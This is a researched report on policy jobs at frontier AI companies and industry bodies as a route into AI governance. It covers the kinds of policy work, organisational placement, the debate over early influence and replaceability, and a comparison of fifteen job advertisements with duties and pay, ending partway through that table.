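# Policy jobs at frontier AI companies and industry bodies as a route into AI governance

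## What policy teams and industry bodies do in AI

Policy teams at frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies work on both government rules for AI and their company's own rules. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Industry bodies, which companies fund or join to agree on shared practices or speak together, also hire policy staff. For some people, these jobs are a way into AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company rules and institutions that determine how people build and use AI.

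*Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which the researcher Miles Brundage wrote for newcomers around 2017, defines AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". Brundage chose "societal" over "governmental" because many people outside government also make policy in the broad sense, so the definition includes the rules companies set.

### Rules still in the making

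Most of the law on frontier AI is only a few years old, and some of it has yet to take effect. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models; the duties start in stages. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies, requires high-revenue developers to report on their standards and on incidents, and carries fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Business Standard's "Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief". From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in "New York RAISE Act" in November 2026. A federal executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government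 access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's October 2026 article "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" described this arrangement as licensing in practice.

Owen Larter, head of frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind, expects AI governance to remain unfinished. He argued in Hindustan Times' *AI governance is never a solved problem* that rules have to follow the scientific understanding of what models can do, which is still growing.

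The new laws also leave much of their detail to the companies they regulate. According to Anthropic's account of how it complies with SB 53, one of the law's main requirements is that a developer publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The company's own staff write this framework, and much of what Anthropic published under the law grew out of practices it had followed since 2023. A person who drafts internal rules at such a company may therefore, without ever meeting a legislator, supply much of the content of a legal duty.

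### One model launch, four kinds of work

Companies use the word "policy" for at least four kinds of work. Launching a new model involves all of them, though not in a strict order.

Before a company can release a new model, its **frontier governance** staff have to take the model through the company's internal rules for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They write and run those rules, and they check that the company meets outside requirements like SB 53. The central document is the safety framework, the company's published rules for how it tests models for dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In an advertisement for a program manager to run it, Anthropic describes a repeating cycle of capability evaluations, risk reports, checks that safeguards are ready,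 and approvals by the board. The evaluations require technical specialists. The governance staff make sure the results arrive, somebody writes the report, and the people who can approve a release have what they need.

OpenAI has advertised a similar job, *Research Program Manager, Governance*, whose duties include preparing assessments for governance bodies and senior leaders, telling research and product teams which reviews apply to their plans, and recording each decision with its conditions and exceptions.

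Frontier governance staff also rewrite the rules fairly often. The first version of Anthropic's framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a substantially changed version 3.0. Its main justification, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do rather than on any one of them. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Because the company can revise its framework several times in half a year, the framework is a weaker constraint than a statute, but the people who draft it also have more to do.

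**Product policy** staff decide what customers may do with the model and how it should respond to them. This is hard in cybersecurity, for example, because an engineer who wants to repair software flaws and a criminal who wants to exploit them may type much the same request. Staff have to decide what to allow, then turn that decision into product requirements, launch guidance and instructions for the people who enforce it. OpenAI's *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager* advertisement describes this work for a single area of risk. OpenAI has a separate team for the model's own conduct, where a *Model Policy Manager* develops criteria for judging how well a model reasons about safety, in areas that include catastrophic risk, mental health and the safety of teenagers. Product policy staff keep revising their rules after launch as reports of misuse come in.

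**Public policy**, which some companies call government affairs or global affairs, represents the company to governments and tries to shape law and regulation. Its staff have to explain new models to officials who may be alarmed by them, and have the company's position ready on any bills the models might affect. OpenAI's *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs* advertisement describes a team that follows legislative proposals around the world, develops the company's positions on them, and speaks for the global affairs department inside the company before product launches. At Anthropic, staff in the *Product Public Policy, Model Development and Research* post are in charge of the policy side of every major model release. Government decisions can affect a company's business immediately. In 2026, Business Standard reported, the Trump administration issued an export-control directive that temporarily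 barred Anthropic from selling two of its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreigners.

**Policy research** means research on governance questions inside a company, some of it published. It has no fixed place in the schedule for a model launch. The work includes designing policies, judging whether they are politically and technically feasible, developing methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and forecasting, according to *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. One of the open questions in the guide is which evaluations a developer should have to carry out before deploying a model. A company that has just evaluated and launched a model has evidence on this question that an outside academic may lack, though it may not let its researchers publish it.

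Public policy staff work mostly with governments. Product policy and frontier governance staff work mostly with the company's own engineers, product managers, lawyers and executives, and frontier governance staff also work with the board. Policy researchers may write for governments or for colleagues. The division has exceptions, and job titles are a poor guide to it. Anthropic's Central Policy team is part of public policy, but the person in Anthropic's *Public Policy, Strategic Advisory* post supports colleagues in federal, state and international affairs and does not need to maintain any outside relationships. The job includes working out the policy strategy for model launches and getting experts who disagree to settle on one company position. OpenAI's *Senior Technical Advisor, National Security Policy, Global Affairs* works in a department that deals with governments but spends part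 of the time connecting it with the company's safety, security and research teams.

### Where policy teams sit in a company

Public policy usually has its own department under a senior executive. At OpenAI that executive is Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. His department has had a vice president of global policy, a head of policy development and a regional head for Asia-Pacific, covering India to Japan and Australia. The regional head was reportedly leaving after six months (The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says*, 2026). Lehane also ran communications for most of 2026, until OpenAI hired a chief corporate affairs officer who reports to its president, Greg Brockman (Forlini, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, 2026). Anthropic created the post of chief global affairs officer only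 in August 2026. Its first holder, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei (Constantin, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, 2026).

Inward-facing work tends to sit closer to the people who build the models. OpenAI lists its governance post under research program management, and its model policy team belongs to Safety Systems, the organisation responsible for making its models safe. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its safety framework, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this post also sits in Safety Systems. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would take over both research and safety. That brings safety staff closer to the research, but also means they answer to the same person as the researchers whose models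 they assess.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent four-person body, outside management, that exists to hold the company to its public-benefit mission. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports and has had to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes to its framework. Frontier governance staff therefore have to prepare regular briefings for the trust as well.

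Google has moved AI responsibility teams both into and out of Google DeepMind. In 2024 it transferred Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled", as Google's *Building for our AI future* put it. News broke in August 2026 that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, as part of a reorganisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Members of the team had tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. Some feared that they would lose access to Gemini's developers, and with it the ability to ask the right research questions. A few asked to transfer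 to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen their ability to inform the safety of its models.

It is too early to tell who was right. The dispute is still a useful warning to anyone reading a company's organisation chart, because the same people can do the same tests under a head of research or a head of lobbying, and the staff involved thought the difference mattered.

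### Three kinds of industry body

Policy staff can also work outside the companies, for industry bodies that several companies belong to. These bodies differ in who may join and in whether they lobby lawmakers and officials on their members' behalf.

Mixed-membership bodies admit charities and academics alongside companies. The best-known example is the Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies founded in 2016. Brundage expected it to foster discussion and consensus but could not yet tell whether it would do much research of its own. Staff at these bodies have to find wording that a company and its critics can both accept.

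Technical bodies that only companies can join have a narrower job. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop shared safety practices for the most capable models, including ways to test for dangerous capabilities. Its counterparts inside the companies are the frontier governance and safety teams.

Trade associations that lobby are much older than the AI industry. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, for example, represent technology companies to lawmakers on many subjects, now including AI. A policy job at a trade association is like public policy work inside a company, except that the policy positions it takes have to suit the membership as a whole.

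People have not always kept these apart. Brundage's guide listed the Partnership on AI under the heading of trade associations, next to the engineers' society IEEE. The distinction matters more now that legislatures are voting on AI bills, because a technical paper on testing and a campaign against a bill require different staff and deserve different kinds of trust.

### From a handful of people to departments

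When OpenAI was about two years old, Brundage listed the places doing serious work on long-term AI policy. He called the list nearly comprehensive, yet it had eight entries, and only three were AI developers: DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI. He estimated that less than 10% of all AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems. In 2019, 80,000 Hours still called AI policy research "a fairly niche topic". The work changed in character as it grew. A former employee told Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, that before Lehane arrived in 2024, OpenAI's staff were high-minded intellectuals who took its mission seriously. Lehane came from political campaigns and had helped the cryptocurrency industry defeat its opponents at elections. Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that by September 2026 OpenAI was enlarging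 its policy team as efforts to regulate AI intensified across the United States. The new posts included state policy in the Northeast, state policy in the Southeast and state cyber defence, according to Mint's *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI*. Titles and regional posts are only rough evidence of growth, and Google's 90-person team included people who test models, but a company with only a handful of policy staff would not divide the American states among them.

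### Four questions and the evidence on them

Anyone considering one of these policy jobs will want to know what the work involves, what skills it takes, how many people compete for it and how much influence it gives over the early rules for AI. Job advertisements are the most direct evidence on the work and the skills, though employers write them to attract applicants. Career records show whom the companies hired and, with hiring figures, give some idea of the competition. Influence is harder to observe, and the evidence on it consists of theoretical arguments, histories of particular laws, records of lobbying and campaign spending, academic studies of industry influence, and the testimony of insiders.

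## Why people argue that these jobs matter early on

Some people argue for taking a policy job at an AI company while the rules are new because a few people with inside knowledge can shape rules that will last. This argument comes largely from Brundage, whose guide appeared on 80,000 Hours' website in June 2017, and from that organisation's later reviews. 80,000 Hours advises people who want their careers to do as much good as possible, and it counts an AI-related catastrophe among the world's most pressing problems. When its writers call a job influential, they usually mean that it could make such a catastrophe less likely. Someone who worries more about copyright or unemployment could use the same argument but might rank the jobs differently.

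### Five premises

Neither Brundage nor 80,000 Hours sets the argument out formally, but it rests on five premises.

1. Companies know things about their models that governments do not. In 2023, in *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that AI developers would understand the technology, its risks and its safest paths far better than anyone else. Benjamin Todd, the organisation's co-founder, gave a more pointed example in May 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast episode. A company whose AI had begun to speed up its own AI research, he said, could keep this secret for at least a couple of months.

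2. Early choices become templates for later rules. Brundage wanted people to work on some questions while AI was less advanced and fewer views and interests were "locked-in". Templates also pass between companies. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours credits Anthropic's first safety framework with apparently prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones within about a year.

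3. Few people are involved at first. Because the talent pool was so small, Brundage wrote, a person might rise very quickly, so it was worth applying for key roles as soon as they opened.

4. Company practice exists before law does. A policy team can try out a rule, such as having outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, before any legislature requires it. 80,000 Hours expected company policy staff to develop and test such rules first and to handle compliance once governments stepped in.

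5. Officials ask the people who have the expertise. Politicians have no time to master every subject they deal with and lean heavily on people they trust, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a career review from 2026.

Suppose a state legislator wants developers to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. Her staff do not know what a reasonable test looks like, so they ask someone at a company that already runs one. The answer goes into the bill, and other states copy the bill. If only a few people could have answered, the one who did has had a large effect without holding public office. This is agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider before anyone drafts a rule.

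Early choices do not always last, which weakens part of this argument. American controls on chip exports began as blacklists of particular Chinese firms and grew under President Biden into restrictions on whole categories of advanced chips. President Trump then rolled the broad controls back in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*.

Officials' need for expertise also helps anyone who has it, regardless of employer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, began studying AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers cared about AI. When interest grew, its researchers were ready and testified to Congress. Its founding director went on to advise the president on technology and national security, according to 80,000 Hours. CSET's history is good evidence for starting early, but it isn't evidence for or against starting at a company.

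Supporters seldom state the argument's sixth premise, which is that the employee can give officials something, or add something to the company's rules, that the company would not have supplied anyway. Most objections to these jobs concern this premise.

### How the advice changed between 2017 and 2026

Brundage was a researcher at Oxford University when he wrote his guide, and he later worked at OpenAI. He called jobs that put policy into practice "hugely influential". He reasoned that the more senior people were in a government or a major AI company, the better placed they would be to determine policy as AI matured. He put Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI high on the list for people who wanted to put ideas into practice.

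He was also fairly unsure about the jobs. He thought that, for the time being, research had more long-term value than advocacy. He expected it to be years before implementing long-term AI policy became critical, and he did not know which institutions would matter most by then. He was confident in recommending only a few kinds of work at DeepMind and OpenAI, including policy. 80,000 Hours later published a separate article urging a significant number of people to build expertise in US AI policy. It interviewed federal officials and congressional staff for the article.

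In June 2023, some months after ChatGPT made AI a political subject, 80,000 Hours published its reviews of governance careers and of work at leading AI companies. The original company review was cautiously favourable. 80,000 Hours wrote that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk, and it listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards as one of three main advantages. It thought companies often lacked the staff to write good internal policies or to work out what to lobby for. It also guessed that many of the top companies would lobby for measures that reduce existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

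80,000 Hours was more cautious in its 2024 revision. It changed "many roles" to "some roles" and removed the chance to shape the company's approach from the list of advantages. It advised that hoping to influence a company's culture or decisions probably should not be a big reason to take a job there. It also added passages on conflicts of interest among governance staff and on how money and colleagues can influence an employee's judgement.

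Between the 2023 review and its revision, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days and replaced the board. Several senior safety staff also resigned, citing a lack of support. The revised review describes both events as reasons for concern but reaches the same overall verdict, "it's complicated".

In the same month, August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of careers, above technical safety research, though it had also become warier of AI companies as employers. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) explains the change. One reason, which favours working at a company, was that policy and governance posts inside key AI organisations can play critical roles in how the technology develops. Another, which counts against it, was that the industry was clearly pushing back against rules meant to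 reduce risk, so those rules needed more advocates.

80,000 Hours has not turned against working at these companies altogether. In August 2026 its job board listed 28 open safety, policy and security roles at OpenAI and another 28 at Google DeepMind. In May 2026 Todd still said the choice was complicated. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that it is very convenient to conclude that the most useful job available is at a company that is famous, growing fast and pays very well, and that people who reach that conclusion should question their motives.

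The advisers have their own interests. The largest funder of 80,000 Hours is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses all of this, and most revisions to its advice have made it less favourable to the companies. In *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, Brundage (2024) also warned readers that his time at OpenAI, in universities and in government had probably biased him.

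### Objections and replies

Policy employees speak for their company, whatever they think privately. A government affairs manager who considers a bill wise still has to oppose it if the executives do. 80,000 Hours thinks company governance staff often do useful work, but points out that they are helping companies shape the rules for themselves and their competitors. In 2023, it wrote that if the best policy were to slow or halt AI development, people with strong ties to the companies might find it difficult to reach that conclusion or argue for it.

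Defenders reply that staff help work out what a company should ask for, and the result is sometimes helpful. 80,000 Hours, for example, has the impression that AI companies were instrumental in President Biden's executive order on AI. On The Cognitive Revolution, Todd discussed a more modest version of this reply. A few concerned insiders could do a lot of good at a careless company, even if it never came round to their view, because the first few safety measures may be valuable and take few resources. He doubted that many people could manage this, because employees who disagree with a company's mission tend to quit within a couple of years. The argument that staff shape a company's position is more convincing for frontier governance and policy research than for public policy, where executives have usually approved the position that staff represent.

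Critics also worry that a respected employee lends the company credibility. An official may trust a company's assurances more because a well-known safety advocate works there, even if that person has no say over the decisions that matter. The usual reply is that employees can withdraw that credibility by objecting or resigning. Current OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments, according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*. Former employees can also draw on their time at the company to add weight to their criticism of it. But a resignation warns outsiders only if the person can explain it. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that they had signed.

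80,000 Hours thinks the main reason to avoid these companies is that the work may speed up AI development, which leaves less time to reduce the risks. It says most jobs at a frontier company do this, either through research or by helping the business succeed. Policy staff could do it indirectly, for instance by defeating a testing requirement that would have delayed a launch. 80,000 Hours thinks jobs aimed at catastrophic risk are less likely to have this effect, and that some may even slow development. It is more worried about communications jobs. It guesses that security work does good even at a very irresponsible company, but that communications work doesn't.

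Another reply is that delay may make later progress faster and leave less time to adapt. If the world keeps building chips while AI research slows, later developers could use all that computing power at once. A further reply is that a careful company in the lead may keep careless ones out, though this helps only if a careful company exists.

Todd suggested on The Cognitive Revolution that much of the disagreement about these jobs stems from how likely people think catastrophe is. Those who think it very likely and see no hope in AI safety research want an indefinite pause, and they regard work at the companies as useless or harmful. Those who expect humanity to avoid catastrophe are more willing to work inside the companies to improve the odds. People may therefore disagree about whether to join a policy team even when they agree about what it does.

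### Would someone else have done the job?

If one candidate turns down a policy job, the company will probably hire another. On this view, called replaceability, a person who takes the job is not responsible for everything that he or she does in it. Suppose Ana and Ben are the two finalists. The effect of Ana taking the job rather than declining it is:

(what Ana does in the job − what Ben would have done in it) + (what Ben does elsewhere − what Ana would have done elsewhere)

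Ana can count a safeguard she gets into the company's framework as her own effect only if Ben would have left it out.

People often use replaceability as an excuse for taking a slightly harmful job, saying it does no real damage because somebody else would have done it anyway. The 2023 review did not discuss this argument. In the revised version, 80,000 Hours calls it weak, for four reasons. A job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the runner-up, so if the work is harmful, they would do more harm. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies are short of talent, so an extra candidate may add to the total amount of work rather than displace someone. Replaceability is usually too hard to model to rely on heavily. And under common-sense morality, people should not do harmful work themselves, even when others would.

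The point about scarce talent undermines the excuse most, because the formula assumes a fixed number of posts. The difficulty of modelling helps 80,000 Hours less, because it makes the good a person might do in the job as uncertain as the harm.

The case for early influence is also weaker if someone else would have taken the job. The hire's own influence is then only the difference between what they do and what the other candidate would have done. In public policy jobs, that difference may be mostly one of skill, because executives decide what either person would tell a legislator. In a job with more discretion, such as drafting the first version of a safety framework, their values could matter a good deal.

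A related excuse is that one more person makes no real difference in a large field. An anonymous adviser told 80,000 Hours that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds only a six-thousandth to the field. The organisation is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical acts. It also fits policy work badly, because if a company has ten people writing policy, one more is a large addition, for good or ill. It is inconsistent to claim that these jobs matter because so few people do them and also that one more person makes no difference.

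### Government, think tanks and evaluators

Unlike company policy teams, governments can make rules binding. 80,000 Hours distinguishes formal power, such as the legal authority to regulate or spend public money, from informal power, such as research, persuasion and agenda-setting. A policy team has some formal power over its own company's products but only informal power over the law. In a guide from early 2026, 80,000 Hours guessed that the five most influential kinds of institution in US AI policy were the White House, federal departments, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups. Companies were not on the list, but the guide covers government and the organisations around it and does not compare them directly with companies.

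Government jobs may also suit the problem better. 80,000 Hours argues that turning an idea into a rule that works is often harder than having the idea, and officials and legislative staff, some of them quite junior, do this work. State legislatures have small staffs with little technical knowledge, so one capable recruit can make an outsized difference.

But not everyone who works at a powerful institution shares its power. Most US federal jobs require citizenship, and many tie a person to one political party. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step because promotion is slow. It also rates the risk of accidental harm as higher in government than on most other governance paths, since governments are slow to undo their mistakes.

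Think tanks give researchers more independence but keep them further from decisions. 80,000 Hours reports that Andrew Selee, a former executive of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, said most think tanks would fail most of the time if judged by whether governments carried out their proposals. According to a summary of Brundage's 2024 advice, industry and government bring people close to the technology and the decisions but restrict what they can publish, while universities and civil society have more independence but less money.

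Independent evaluators test companies' models, so they can gain some of the inside knowledge that employees have without sharing the company's interests. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for dangerous capabilities before release. 80,000 Hours notes that the companies cooperated voluntarily, so they could have refused. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do similar work, though they cannot match company pay.

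People can move between these employers. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, according to 80,000 Hours. A company job may therefore matter most for its career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that help in later jobs. But governments and evaluators value independence and may hesitate to hire an applicant who still holds shares in a company they oversee.

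Nobody has measured which employer gives a person the most influence, so the rankings are informed guesses. The companies' clearest advantage is knowledge of their own models, and it shrinks whenever a law or agreement lets officials and evaluators examine those models.

### What "early" means in 2026

When Brundage wrote his guide, there was very little AI law to influence. Now several laws on frontier AI are in force or about to take effect, and the largest companies have policy departments. The early period is more or less over for rules on publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. As early as August 2024, 80,000 Hours observed that the days of "very few roles" in AI governance had passed.

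The politics of AI are less settled than the law. Many lawmakers are only now forming their views, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, which cites a Washington Post poll in which 51% of voters trusted neither party to handle AI. Supporters can also measure "early" by the technology, in which case someone who works in 2026 on rules for very powerful AI is still early. In the fastest scenario Todd described on The Cognitive Revolution, AI automates AI research within one to four years, and he expects the best chances to have an effect to come in the years just before and after very powerful AI. He wants governments to prepare by tracking large concentrations of computing power, building ways to switch them off quickly, and agreeing in advance which dangerous behaviour should trigger an emergency response.

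These arguments about timing warrant some suspicion, because calling the present "early" adds nothing if people can say it every year. Brundage called the questions urgent in 2017, and 80,000 Hours was telling company employees in 2026 that their influence "may disappear soon". However, Brundage did predict that practical policy work would become critical only after some years, and the recent run of legislation fits that prediction. Political opportunities can also open suddenly. Congress passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his 1906 novel about the meatpacking industry, and 80,000 Hours concludes that people need expertise and contacts before such an opportunity arises.

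The premises weaken at different rates as the field matures. The claim that few people are involved has weakened most, because a newcomer now joins a department and takes on part of its work. The information gap narrows when companies have to report on their models, but it can widen again with each new model. Officials still need advice but have many more people to ask. Where a law already exists, other legislatures copy it, so company staff spend more of their time complying with it or seeking amendments. The case is therefore weaker for someone joining a team that works on established duties than for someone working on a problem no law yet covers.

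### What would count for or against the case

Five kinds of observation would help to test the argument:

1. **Borrowed rules.** It would support the case if lawmakers took definitions or procedures from documents that company policy staff wrote. It would count against it if they got the same ideas from academics, advocates or their own experts.
2. **Changed positions.** The case needs examples of employees who persuaded a company to accept a rule it would otherwise have fought. If dissenting staff usually leave and the company's position stays the same, the employer has the influence and the employee does not.
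3. **The aims of lobbying.** If companies spend mainly to weaken or delay binding rules, their policy jobs may be influential in the opposite direction from the one 80,000 Hours hopes for.
4. **Careers afterwards.** Early recruits who later hold senior posts in government or at evaluators would support the argument from career capital, especially if people who started elsewhere rarely reach the same posts.
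5. **Room for newcomers.** If recent recruits still draft new rules and advise on unsettled questions, the early period has not ended. If companies hire mostly experienced lobbyists and compliance managers for narrow posts, it probably has.

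## What job advertisements show about the work, skills and pay

Fifteen advertisements for policy jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each list the duties, the requirements and a US salary, which makes them easy to compare. Eight date from 2026, and the other seven have no posting date, so a few may be older. Nine come from the companies' own recruitment pages and six from job boards that reprint the companies' advertisements.

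These fifteen advertisements are the ones that were available in full, so they are not a representative sample. Eight are from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind. None is from Meta or Microsoft. Eleven are for public policy posts, and all but two list Washington as a possible location. OpenAI has had 800 jobs of all kinds open at once, so its eight are a small part of its recruitment.

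### Six jobs in detail

The adviser in Anthropic's Public Policy, Strategic Advisory post manages the company's written policy positions. An important position may exist as a position paper, a fact sheet and talking points, and Anthropic wants one person to know which version is current, who it is for and who may see it. The adviser also tests wording on different audiences and prepares plans for events that need a response within days.

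Getting the company to agree on a position is harder. Suppose a state bill would make developers report serious incidents within a day. Security staff want longer to investigate, lawyers dislike the definition of an incident, and the government relations team thinks a company known for safety can't be seen to oppose the bill. The adviser hears them out, decides when the argument has gone on long enough, and writes down the result. Anthropic wants someone who "prioritizes closure over deliberation". Deciding when to end the debate can give the adviser some influence over the outcome, though executives presumably have the last word on anything important.

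OpenAI's *US External Affairs Associate, Global Affairs* spends much more time with people outside the company. The associate gets to know civil rights, labour, education and community groups, as well as researchers, and some of these distrust OpenAI. The job also involves telling colleagues about their worries, which include child safety, job losses and energy costs, and preparing executives to meet them. OpenAI describes this as listening and joint design rather than one-way education. But it also wants the associate to find "trusted validators", meaning respected outsiders who can help communities understand AI and benefit from it, and credible people to inform its advocacy in Congress and the states. A charity that works with the associate might get a product changed, but it might also improve OpenAI's reputation, much as a well-known safety advocate does by joining the staff.

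Some policy work is highly technical. An AI agent that books a flight has to show the airline's website whom it is acting for and what it may spend, and the customer needs a way to withdraw permission. Engineers from many companies settle questions like these in standards bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. OpenAI's *Agent Standards Specialist, Global Affairs* writes proposals for these bodies, negotiates over them, and recommends which efforts OpenAI should lead, watch or oppose. Applicants should understand the protocols websites use for logins and permissions and have helped write formal specifications. The job is in global affairs, but OpenAI describes the positions the specialist develops as technical and separate from its broader public policy, and engineers keep control of the systems themselves.

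OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* also works between engineers and outsiders, in this case federal agencies. OpenAI created the job after the government ordered more national security testing of advanced AI, including classified benchmarks. Technical staff will often design the tests and interpret the results, but a policy employee who can't run a test can still influence its terms. The lead manages the relationship with the agencies and helps decide what the tests cover, what access the agencies get and how both sides share the findings.

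A governance manager at Google DeepMind would do similar work on a wider range of risks. According to the advertisement, *Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy, DeepMind*, the manager sets up routine procedures for classified and unclassified government tests of the company's models and negotiates how to disclose incidents across borders. The manager also represents the company at international standards bodies and the Frontier Model Forum, turns new standards into steps that teams complete before a launch, and defines criteria for outside auditors and the access they should have. The manager would help set the terms on which outsiders check the company's models, or at least the terms the company argues for. Of the fifteen jobs, this one is probably closest to what supporters of early influence have in mind.

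Anthropic's *Political Programs Lead* (2026), advertised on October 2, is a job working with politicians before they take office. The lead builds a program for the 2028 presidential election, which involves identifying possible candidates in each party, offering them all AI policy briefings on equal terms, preparing Anthropic's executives to talk to them, and planning for the transition to a new administration. Candidates for Congress and for state and local office get briefings too. The lead also organises supporters in states and districts that matter to the company and manages its political giving. Part of that giving goes through a political action committee (PAC), a fund that passes employees' voluntary donations on to candidates. Anthropic's *Political Programs Manager* (2026), a narrower post from April, mainly involved running the PAC and keeping it within the law.

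Companies often deal with presidential campaigns through their government affairs staff, but a dedicated program is unusual. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election*, reports that Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, had not seen such a formal program and read it as an effort to shape or stave off regulation. Katie Harbath, who runs a technology policy consultancy, saw it as a way to start building relationships with whoever is in the White House in 2029. Anthropic wrote that it wants candidates to understand "the case for governing it well", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for regulation. The lead's daily work might look much the same whether the company wanted stronger or weaker rules, so the advertisement can't show which interpretation is right.

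### The fifteen posts compared

Three of the other public policy posts involve persuading or coordinating people. OpenAI's *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs* manages relationships with members of Congress and their staff. OpenAI's *National Security Lead, State and Local Government, Global Affairs* works with emergency managers, election security officials and police. Anthropic's *Policy Campaign Manager* keeps lobbyists, press staff and outside allies working to one plan, and Anthropic describes the core skill as "orchestration, not analysis". The campaign manager also proposes position papers inside trade associations and gathers other members' support for them, so a position that began at one company can reach legislators as the view of a whole industry.

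The two product policy posts involve quite different work. Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) is in charge of the rules on who may use the models' most sensitive cyber capabilities, and is the company's main policy contact for regulators on the subject. The person in OpenAI's *Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships* role sets up councils of outside experts, arranges research with universities, and tracks how their advice informs the company's decisions.

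| Employer | Title | Kind of policy work | Main duties | Experience asked for | Base pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Political Programs Lead | Public policy | Brief candidates, organise supporters, manage political giving | Campaigns or political programs; 12+ years preferred | $295,000–345,000 |
| Anthropic | Policy Campaign Manager | Public policy | Coordinate campaigns on policy issues | 8–15+ years in public affairs, campaigns or similar | $295,000 |
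| Anthropic | Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms | Product policy | Set access rules, report to regulators | Extensive work in cybersecurity policy | $285,000–330,000 |
| Anthropic | Public Policy, Strategic Advisory | Public policy | Maintain written positions, settle internal disagreements | Message development and crisis response; 8+ years preferred | $265,000–295,000 |
| Anthropic | Political Programs Manager | Public policy | Run the PAC and other political giving | 7+ years running a PAC or similar | $230,000 |
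| OpenAI | Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships | Product policy | Run expert councils and research partnerships | Partnerships or advisory bodies; product policy or a related field | $302,000–335,000 plus equity |
| OpenAI | National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead | Public policy | Manage relations with agencies that test models | Specialist cyber background | $252,000–342,000 plus equity |
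| OpenAI | US Congressional Lead | Public policy | Manage relations with Congress | 8+ years, with credibility among Republicans | $252,000–280,000 plus equity |
| OpenAI | National Security Lead, State and Local Government | Public policy | Work with state and city security officials | 10+ years in homeland security or similar | $201,600–325,000 plus equity |
| OpenAI | US External Affairs Associate | Public policy | Build relations with civil society | Deep experience and an established network | $171,000–280,000 plus equity |
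| OpenAI | Agent Standards Specialist | Public policy (technical standards) | Draft and negotiate standards for AI agents | Strong record in technical standards or security | $171,000–280,000 plus equity |
| OpenAI | Public Policy Manager | Public policy | Analyse draft laws, develop positions | Technology policy in government or a company | $171,000–280,000 plus equity |
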